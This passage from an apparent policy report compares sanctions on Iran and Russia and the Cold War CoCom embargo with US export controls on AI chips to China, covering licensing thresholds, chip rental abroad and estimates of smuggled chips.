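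Iran's oil exports fell by nearly half in a few years. At constant oil prices, that alone would have cut its export earnings by about a third. Large fines for past violations, including $8.9 billion for the French bank BNP Paribas in 2014, led banks to avoid even the trade with Iran that was still legal. Sanctions exempted food and medicine, but importers struggled to find a bank that would process the payments, and both shortages and poverty grew.

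Ordinary Iranians bore much of this cost, and the middle class in particular began to press for negotiations. In 2013 Hassan Rouhani won the presidency on a promise of economic recovery and sanctions relief. In CNAS's view, these grievances had political consequences because Iran was relatively open, whereas North Korea's government could largely ignore similar hardship. In 2015 Iran and six major powers concluded the nuclear agreement. Iran accepted international inspections, capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent, and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment. Most of these limits were to last 10 to 15 years.

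The Iran nuclear deal is probably the best modern example of economic pressure leading to a bargain over a strategic technology, but sanctions weren't the only cause. American officials who took part in the talks have said that a credible threat of military strikes was essential to their leverage. Hassan Rouhani's election in 2013 can't be the whole explanation either, because American and Iranian officials had already met secretly in Oman in 2012.

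The demand had also changed. The Security Council had told Iran to stop enriching, but the agreement let it continue within limits. Iran gave up much less than was originally asked, so less economic pain was needed to get its agreement. The pressure brought Iran to negotiate over its nuclear programme, but had not stopped the programme from growing in the meantime. As the sanctions grew harsher, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013, which gave it more to bargain with.

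### Iran after the American withdrawal

Iran received less relief than it had hoped for. Banks and energy companies remembered the fines and mostly stayed away. The American government had waived many sanctions without repealing the laws behind them, so it could easily restore the sanctions if Iran cheated. This also made long-term investment in Iran look risky, because a new American president could restore the sanctions even if Iran complied.

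In 2018 the first Trump administration withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions. It considered the agreement too weak and wanted to restrain Iran's conduct in the region as well as its nuclear work. UN inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. Iran kept to them for about another year, then began to exceed them one by one. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent normally used in weapons. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this material, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

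Renewed sanctions were not the only cause, since Iran moved to 60 per cent enrichment days after an explosion at its main enrichment site, for which it blamed Israel. But the end of the agreement had removed most of Iran's economic reason to comply, and a bigger stockpile gave it something to trade in future talks. The sanctions also became less effective as the international coalition broke up, and by the end of 2025 Iran was exporting more than 2 million barrels of oil a day.

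In June 2025, after Israel had begun its own strikes on Iran, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites while still negotiating with Tehran. According to CNAS, Washington acted after Iran rejected a proposal to end all enrichment on its territory. That proposal was much closer to the original UN demand than to the 2015 compromise. The attacks damaged the programme physically, which the sanctions had failed to do, but they also ended the negotiations.

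### The 2026 war and the Strait of Hormuz

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran on a much larger scale. Their opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. Iran responded by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Before the war the strait handled 20 per cent of the world's oil, according to MarineLink's *Iran Condemns New US Sanctions, Mediators Step Up Efforts to Reopen Hormuz* (2026). Energy prices rose so sharply that the United States eased some sanctions on Iran to bring more oil to market.

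The US Navy also blockaded Iran. A blockade does economic damage, but it relies on warships, so Iran's case stops being a test of sanctions alone once the blockade begins.

On 17 June President Trump signed an interim agreement with Iran. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, while the United States waived sanctions and immediately let Iran sell its oil freely. The Irish Times' *What is in the US-Iran deal* (2026) reports that the deal would also extend an existing ceasefire by 60 days, reopen the strait and start nuclear negotiations. The next day oil tankers were passing through the strait and the United States said it had lifted the blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026).

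Iran and the United States had both been under economic pressure, and both made concessions. Iran offered to reduce its uranium stockpile, but only after a war, so the deal is weak evidence of what sanctions could have achieved without one. The United States' offer on oil was also a major concession. Iran seems to have gained more leverage over the United States by threatening the world's oil supply than by building up uranium for years.

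The understanding collapsed in July. In late August the Trump administration told other countries to cut business ties with Iran or face secondary sanctions, in what it called an "economic D-Day". It didn't penalise anyone that day, but by the end of the week it was planning to restrict a large Egyptian bank, Banque Misr, for doing business with Iran.

By September the blockade was back in place, and negotiators were discussing an exchange in stages that would start with reopening the strait and ending the blockade. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) quotes people close to the talks as saying that Iran's leaders recognised the economic cost of a long confrontation, but that neither side wanted to give up its leverage first. So the pressure was hurting, but each government doubted that the other would keep its side of a bargain.

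The talks were still stalled in late November, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran was demanding an end to the sanctions and the blockade, along with the other terms of the June agreement. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that on 4 December Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. By then American forces had turned back or diverted at least 163 vessels under the blockade. They had also guided more than 4,000 commercial ships, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude oil, out through the strait in recent months. Ships could therefore get through under military protection, but conditions were far from normal, as tankers were still coming under attack and the Americans had destroyed two Iranian mine-laying drones within a week.

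President Trump now argues that the blockade is damaging Iran's economy so badly that the United States needs neither a deal nor more military action. Under that approach, pressure meant to produce a deal would become long-term containment. Since 2018, economic pressure on Iran has brought no lasting limit on its nuclear programme. The most it has done is contribute to an interim agreement that lasted a few weeks.

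### Sanctions on Russia

Western sanctions on Russia began when it annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. Europe depended on Russian oil and gas, so the United States and the European Union avoided measures that would disrupt current supplies. They restricted technology for new Arctic, deepwater and shale oil projects, and limited long-term lending to Russian banks and companies. Russia had eight years to adapt before its full invasion of Ukraine. It built up foreign reserves, replaced some foreign technology with inferior and more expensive domestic versions, and set up its own payment card and bank messaging systems.

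After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the states imposing sanctions wanted it to withdraw and wanted to make the war harder to fund and supply. They froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Countries had never done this to such a large economy without being at war with it. They also cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT. The rouble lost about half its value within days. The central bank raised interest rates to 20 per cent, and the government forced exporters to convert their foreign earnings into roubles. The currency soon recovered most of its losses, and the economy shrank much less in 2022 than forecasters had predicted.

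The freeze took away Russia's savings, but Russia still earned foreign currency from oil and gas. In late 2022 the G7 countries introduced a price cap to reduce that income while keeping the oil flowing. Western firms could ship or insure Russian oil only if it sold at or below the cap. At first the cap worked fairly well, because buyers used it to negotiate large discounts. Russia then assembled a "shadow fleet" of tankers that operated without Western services, a method Iran had pioneered. China was buying 45 per cent of Russia's oil exports by November 2025. Europe kept exemptions for gas, and the United States didn't fully sanction Gazprombank, which processed the gas payments, until November 2024. When it did, it described the bank as a key channel for buying military equipment.

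Export controls cut off direct sales to Russia of advanced chips, machine tools and other goods with military uses, so Russia turned to traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the Gulf and Central Asia, who bought and resold the goods. Smaller Chinese banks with few Western connections helped settle the payments. The volume of this trade is hard to measure because the traders hide the final buyer, and customs statistics may show only a sale to a company in Hong Kong or Kyrgyzstan. The volume also depends on how actively the governments imposing sanctions pursue the intermediaries. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, note that the Trump administration stopped updating its enforcement against third parties in January 2025.

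### What the war costs Russia now

Sanctions have not stopped Russia's war in Ukraine. Early Western hopes that they would force President Putin to seek peace proved to be an illusion, in the words of GlobalCapital's *Russia's war economy is running out of steam*. Russia spent $263 billion on its military between 2022 and 2024, which helped the economy grow by more than 4 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. A government can keep output growing by ordering more tanks and shells, so GDP can rise even while sanctions hurt the economy.

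Russia's manufacturing growth in 2025 was concentrated in the branches that serve the war. Their output grew by 20 per cent, while all other manufacturing grew by only 0.4 per cent, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Export controls did not stop war production from expanding, but it might have expanded faster, or produced better weapons at lower cost, if Russia had been able to buy parts freely. The 20 per cent figure does not show whether this is so, because it measures the value added in these industries and not the quality of what they make.

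Russia's economy has now mostly stopped growing. It shrank by 0.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, then grew by 1.3 per cent in the second and 1 per cent in the third, according to official data reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Russian economy growth slows to 1 percent in third quarter* (2026). In October BOFIT forecast growth of around 1 per cent for the whole of 2026 and around half a per cent in 2027. It found that Russia was having more trouble financing its budget deficit but could still pay for the war and produce what the war required.

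Households and civilian businesses bear the burden of that choice. In May, The Moscow Times' *Russia Cuts 2026 Growth Forecast* (2026) reported a government forecast that growth in real incomes would fall from 7.7 per cent in 2025 to 1.6 per cent in 2026, growth in consumer spending would fall from 4 to 1.2 per cent, and investment would keep shrinking. Living standards are rising more slowly rather than falling, which may partly explain why the slowdown has produced little political pressure. *Russia Settles for Stagnation*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that Russia can finance the war and control inflation only by giving up growth. But it predicts no collapse, since the national debt is only about 17 per cent of GDP and the banks are stable.

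Sanctions have probably made the war more expensive for Russia, but nobody can say precisely how much of the cost comes from them, because other things have also hurt its economy. The war itself has caused inflation and taken workers away from civilian industry. Ukrainian attacks on energy facilities have forced Russia to restrict fuel exports. Sanctions have discouraged private investment, but so have Russia's own measures against foreign companies.

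The 2026 war with Iran has restored some of the revenue Russia lost to sanctions. The United States was trying to put pressure on two large oil producers at once, but its attack on Iran disrupted oil supplies, which raised prices and increased Russia's export revenue. The United States also paused sanctions on certain Russian energy transactions to relieve the shortage.

### How a leading AI power would differ

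In South Africa and Iran, private companies did much of the damage, and governments had only partial control over them. Lenders pulled out of South Africa before American law required it, and banks refused even legal business with Iran. This increased the pressure but also made relief harder, because banks may stay away after a government lifts its sanctions. An AI developer that regained legal access to foreign chips might likewise hesitate to rely on them.

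Economic pain changed policy only where the people who suffered could influence the government, and where the government had become less attached to the policy or could keep part of it. South Africa's rulers faced a revolt that they couldn't end by force. Iran's voters elected a president who promised negotiations, and Iran got to keep enriching uranium. Russia's government has faced no comparable pressure at home and still wants to win the war. Targeted governments can also use sanctions to strengthen their position. Sabatini and Isard point out that sanctions have sometimes concentrated economic power in those governments' hands, and have pushed Russia, Iran, China and North Korea closer together.

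South Africa is a particularly weak guide to a confrontation over AI. It relied on short-term foreign loans, while China is a large net lender to the rest of the world. Most South Africans also wanted what foreign governments demanded. Some people in the United States or China might support foreign pressure for safer AI, but few in either country would support a demand to fall behind the other.

Iran is a closer parallel to AI, because the dispute concerned an advanced technology with both civilian and military uses. But Iran's nuclear programme cost money and earned little, whereas AI brings in revenue, so AI would be harder to give up. A deal on AI would also be harder to verify. The 2015 agreement could tie sanctions relief to the number of centrifuges and the amount of uranium, which inspectors can measure. Inspectors have no equally accepted way to measure how capable a country's AI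 is, although they could count large data centres.

Of the three countries, Russia is the most similar to China in its nuclear arsenal and its expectation of lasting conflict with the West, but China's economy is several times larger. Russia depends on oil revenue, and it can sell oil to many buyers. Its weapons can use older chips in quantities small enough for traders to hide, whereas a leading AI industry needs the newest chips in enormous numbers. Denying an AI power chips could therefore restrict it more than sanctions have restricted Russia, even if it is no more likely to change the government's mind.

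A state that goes further in coercing another risks retaliation, as the Strait of Hormuz shows. Iran has a small economy and had just lost much of its leadership, yet it could still disrupt a fifth of the world's oil supply. Without firing on any ships, China could do similar damage by restricting exports of refined minerals.

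## The Cold War technology embargo: what CoCom delayed and what it did not

From January 1950 until 1994, the United States and its allies worked through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee, to limit the technology that the Soviet bloc could buy. Its main purpose was to deny the bloc technology, so its success should be judged by how much it slowed Soviet technological progress. CoCom is the closest precedent for trying to hold back a rival superpower in AI.

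### How CoCom worked

CoCom, whose members included the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, was not based on a treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. Members kept the committee's work secret, partly because publicity might have forced some governments to leave.

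American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. The United States threatened by law to end aid to countries that sold banned goods to communist states, but never did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the threat was weakening.

The members agreed on three lists, one for weapons, one for nuclear materials and equipment, and one for industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list. It divided goods into those members would not sell, those they would sell in limited quantities, and those they would sell but track afterwards. The lists were secret, but anyone could work out most of the industrial one from the public American control list, which marked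 the items that only the United States restricted.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed product could ask its government to request an exception. Members considered these requests at a weekly meeting in Paris, where any member could veto a sale but seldom did. In 1977 CoCom refused 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. CoCom refused none of the 419 requests that came from American exporters. Allied governments complained of hypocrisy, and some suspected that Washington delayed their requests to help American companies win the business.

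Enforcement was up to each government, under its own laws. CoCom couldn't punish a member that broke the rules, and it relied on exporters to report their own sales. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a short briefing from the early 1980s, called this perhaps the greatest limit on CoCom's effectiveness.

### From products to know-how

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon asked a task force of executives and officials, led by J. Fred Bucy of the chip maker Texas Instruments, whether export controls covered the right things. The Defense Science Board published the task force's answer in 1976 as *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, which became known as the Bucy Report.

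Bucy's group argued that know-how mattered far more than products. A country that buys a computer gets a computer. If it learns to design and build computers, it gains an ability that it can keep improving and that the seller can't take back. The group wanted to concentrate controls on:

- detailed instructions for designing and manufacturing a product
- "keystone" equipment, meaning the specialised machine that completes a production line
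- products that come with extensive training or technical support

It recommended lifting controls on most other products, except those of direct military importance. It also recommended that the United States refuse to sell technology that would be a leap forward for the buyer but consider selling technology that would be only a small step. It gave little weight to buyers' promises to use equipment only for civilian purposes.

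Know-how proved hard to control. Allied governments objected that they had no legal power over it, and that nobody could separate a technology from the product containing it. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025, *Texas National Security Review*), the new approach did not lead to shorter lists either. The Pentagon listed about 15 broad areas of critical technology, and American officials also pressed CoCom to adopt wider controls. Most know-how has both civilian and military uses, which made it harder to say where the controls should stop.

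Later evidence supported only part of Bucy's argument. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reports that Soviet engineers learned a great deal from finished products. For example, they based a microprocessor on Intel's 8080A and copied part of its product number. But Bucy's group was right about keystone equipment. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics. Current American controls on China cover both chips and the machines that make them.

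### Growing lists, leaks and quarrels

Lind and Mastanduno conclude from CoCom that lists of controlled goods grow, banned technology still gets through, and the partners quarrel. They expect all three to happen again with China.

CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. It then shrank to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976. From 1952, CoCom's members applied stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union. Allied support for the stricter controls faded after the war, as Gray recounts in *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, and those controls ended in 1957.

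Controls tightened again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions, according to the National Academies, and pressed for tighter limits on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. So the controls expanded when the Soviet threat seemed to rise and contracted when governments cared more about trade. A count of items is a crude measure of the controls, since one entry can cover a single machine or a whole technology.

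The evidence of leakage is much stronger. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The Soviet Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, collected requests from weapons designers and passed them to the intelligence services and other agencies. In the late 1970s it set aside the equivalent of about $1.4 billion a year to buy Western documents and equipment.

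Even so, the collectors fully or partly met only about a third of the requests each year. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took this as a strong sign that export controls and other security measures were having an effect. But the number of requests was growing by about 15 per cent a year, so the low success rate could also mean that designers were asking for more.

The best-known leak was discovered in 1987, when American analysts found that Soviet submarines had unusually advanced propellers. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, had broken CoCom's rules by selling computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter propellers, and NATO found the submarines harder to track.

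Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down. It changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment, also against the rules. When rivals break an embargo, a company that obeys it loses the sale and the buyer gets the technology anyway, so one violation makes the next more tempting.

The worst quarrels among the allies were over pipelines. In 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union the large steel pipe it needed for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. The United States went through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan went on selling. The Soviet Union also expanded its own pipe production and finished the pipeline about a year late.

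Twenty years later the dispute was about a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". Lind and Mastanduno judge that the sanctions barely affected the Soviet Union.

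In the gas pipeline dispute, Washington was withholding technology to punish Soviet behaviour. Its allies had agreed only to withhold technology of military value, so Washington was asking them to give up trade for a purpose they had never accepted. If a government uses controls meant to deny technology as punishment for the target's latest offence, it can lose the cooperation it needs to keep that technology from the target.

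### How much CoCom slowed Soviet technology

Nobody has a precise figure for the delay. Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's work on export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. His role gave him reason to think well of the programme. The estimate, as Lind and Mastanduno report it, also doesn't separate the effect of the controls from other causes of the lead.

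By the 1980s American officials were more worried. In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had helped the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits in weapons. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense put the West's lead in microelectronics at 4 to 6 years, down from 10 to 12 in the mid-1970s. It attributed much of the Soviet progress to manufacturing equipment obtained through illegal trade.

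These figures are difficult to reconcile, because Mountain's two-to-five-year American lead in 1978 is well below the Pentagon's estimate for a few years earlier. The size of the lead depends heavily on what is measured. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates when each side first delivered equivalent products. It found that American leads ranged from three years in internal memory to more than 10 in high-performance magnetic storage, and that counting quality and production volume would widen the gap by several years. CIA analysts also expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind during the 1980s, while the Pentagon was warning that the Soviets had narrowed the gap considerably.

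The West's technological lead, whether it lasted or shrank, doesn't show whether CoCom worked, because we don't know what the lead would have been under free trade. Pentagon studies, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, tried to estimate what the embargo was worth. They calculated that access to the denied technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence in response. Both ends of the US range are exactly 14.6 times the Soviet figures, so the US range was probably calculated from the Soviet savings and adds little independent evidence.

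The case that CoCom helped preserve the Western lead is still reasonable. *From CoCom to Collapse*, an article in the student newspaper the SAIS Observer, describes this as the consensus view. It gives the credit mainly to conditions outside the committee: a shared fear of the Soviet Union, America's economic dominance and its hold on advanced technology. Lind and Mastanduno also accept that the controls plausibly helped when the allies coordinated them well, but they point out that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite its technological lag.

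European and Japanese officials saw a smaller effect. When the Office of Technology Assessment asked them whether anything would have been different without CoCom, they generally answered "yes, but not much". Their governments would have restricted military technology anyway, and the Soviet Union had few exports with which to pay for more imports. On this evidence, CoCom probably delayed Soviet electronics by some years but did not stop the Soviet Union from building weapons that could threaten the West.

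### Could the Soviet economy use what it obtained?

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union's main problem was its own economy. Planners rewarded factory managers for meeting production quotas, and installing new technology could disrupt output. Managers also faced little competition and had few direct links with other industries. At one chemical plant, managers given an instruction to open a valve made the British supplier specify the use of both hands and the number of turns.

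Legal sales test this argument better than smuggled equipment, which usually arrives without the manufacturer's engineers or spare parts, so disappointing results could be due to the embargo itself. In the 1970s a Japanese company built a complete factory for computer memory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, and supplied extensive documentation. According to the CIA, the factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 per cent of what it should have produced in that time. According to the CIA's information, the cause was poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. Hanson found a similar pattern in the chemical industry, where imported plants left the Soviet Union dependent on further imports.

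The armed forces used foreign technology much better. The Office of the Secretary of Defense found that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year were benefiting from it in the early 1980s. The Soviets estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years of development. The Pentagon thought that Soviet figures for the money saved this way were, if anything, too low. The CIA believed that the most important military projects had enough computers, while most other users faced shortages and delays.

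The Soviet economy's weakness therefore explains the general lag in civilian technology better than it explains any delay in weapons. This matters for judging CoCom because its main target was the military. It also means the Soviet record could mislead a government whose target has a more capable economy.

China is such a target. Chinese firms learned from foreign investors and went on to dominate industries such as solar panels and batteries. China is also much harder to isolate. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that export controls will work less well against China than they did against the Soviet Union.

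However, a target that is good at using technology also loses more when an embargo cuts off its supply. Suppose a country would buy 100 advanced machines under free trade, and an embargo lets only 30 through. If its factories get 20 per cent of the possible output from each machine, the embargo reduces their output from the equivalent of 20 fully used machines to 6. If they get 90 per cent, it reduces their output from 90 to 27. The more capable country loses 63 and the less capable one loses 14, but the more capable country's 27 is still more than the 20 the other would have had under free trade. The more capable country is also more likely to learn to build the machines itself, which would reduce its loss over time.

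How much a leak matters also depends on what gets out. A single set of radar documents can improve a generation of fighter aircraft, and a more capable target will make better use of them. Smuggled AI chips make much difference only in large numbers.

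## How chip controls on China work and how much gets through

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, decides which chips need a licence and who can get one, and has rewritten the rules several times.

### Performance limits and chips designed to fit under them

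BIS's first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered AI chips, supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits as a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second.

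BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. Multiplying by bit length adjusts for chips' ability to process shorter numbers faster, so 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers also score 4,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

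A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, as Nvidia's A100 and H100 did. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, using almost the same processors with slower connections. The slower connections kept the new chips under one of the limits, so Nvidia could sell them without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test, so a TPP of at least 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 was also restricted. Without the density test, a designer could have split a banned processor into several small ones and sold them together. Nvidia responded with another chip for China,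 the H20, which was weak enough to stay under the new limits.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a much wider system that would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and added a control on the trained parameters of certain advanced closed models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the framework. The earlier restrictions on China stayed in force. But the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters were unsure which parts still applied, because the framework had absorbed some of those restrictions.

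### What a licence for an H200 requires

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that he called this payment a tariff.

The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licensing policy. Until then, it had reviewed applications for such chips under a presumption of denial, so it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, is eligible for this review, but Nvidia's best chips aren't.

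To get this review, the exporter has to show that:

- the sale won't delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of what American customers have received
- the chips won't go to prohibited or military users
- the buyer will screen its own customers, to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely
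- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment

The exporter must also list any remote users with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. An exporter that meets all these conditions gets a review, but BIS can still refuse the licence.

The easing covers only chips that go directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence if the chips would reach China from a third country, or if a Chinese company wants them for a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia.

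Allowing China to buy the H200 instead of only the H20 greatly reduced the gap between the best chip sold in America and the best one China could legally buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's B300 has 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, but only 3.54 times that of the H200. At release prices, a Chinese buyer could get about 39 per cent as much processing power as an American buyer for the same money, up from 19 per cent. These figures are based on theoretical peak performance. They don't account for memory or include the chips Nvidia has released since 2025.

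### Renting chips abroad

The uncertainty left by the diffusion framework mattered most for Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023 they had needed a licence for the strongest chips, regardless of where the chips were delivered. After exporters asked whether this rule still applied, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, though data centres already using such chips could continue until further notice.

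However, this applied only to acquiring chips, and Chinese companies could still rent them. The best-known supplier was Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Between 2023 and November 2025 it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more. Such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

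Some analysts thought the United States should keep rental legal. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that rental brought profits to American companies and let Washington see what Chinese laboratories were doing. Washington could also cut the laboratories off almost instantly. In Hirschman's terms, China would get the supply effect and the United States the influence effect. But a cutoff can't take away the models the laboratories have already trained, so rental makes much more sense for a government that wants bargaining power than for one that wants to slow China down now.

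To slow China down, the United States requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides more than a combined 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That equals about 760 H200s. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer across many small sites. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips.

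Sending advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now requires a licence whoever the customer is, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad, and formally repeals most of the diffusion framework.

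The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department, which now has to enforce the rule, had resisted it to the end.

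Suppliers reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they couldn't deliver servers already on order. But the paper also points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

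Controlling the rental of computing power differs from controlling chip shipments. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), officials now have to manage how computing power accumulates and who uses it over time. A customs officer can inspect a crate of servers, but finding out whether a data centre in Brazil is working for a Chinese company depends largely on the centre's own records.

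### Diversion and stockpiles

Chips also reach China physically. In most of the alleged smuggling cases that Grunewald describes, a little-known company in a third country orders far more AI chips than its business seems to need, and suppliers sell them anyway. One firm in Bangkok reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts, while Thailand's data centres have a total capacity of only a few hundred megawatts.

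Proving that chips went to China is harder. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the company's chips and couldn't find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the missing chips in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Commerce Department had begun investigating in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), but Nvidia didn't put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list until June 2025.

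C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three likely routes around the chip controls. In one, Chinese universities and research institutions acquired the chips directly rather than through a data-centre company.

The controls' underlying weakness is that nobody can reliably trace a chip after its sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the controls assume an ability to check who is using a chip, detect diversion through third countries and stop buyers from combining many weaker chips, but provide no means of doing so.

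Each new rule restricts future sales but leaves China with the chips it has already stockpiled. Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 until the 2023 rule banned their sale, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s. Stockpiled chips do fall behind newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years, so the best chip from three years ago has about a quarter of the performance of the best new one.

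### How many restricted chips have reached China

Published estimates vary widely, partly because they cover different periods and use different units. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100.

CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI built a database of smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations and unreported cases, and checked the result against a separate estimate based on the number of smugglers and the size of their deals. SoftwareSeni's *Nvidia Chip Smuggling and the Taiwan China Semiconductor Crackdown* reports the adjusted range as 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of about 660,000.

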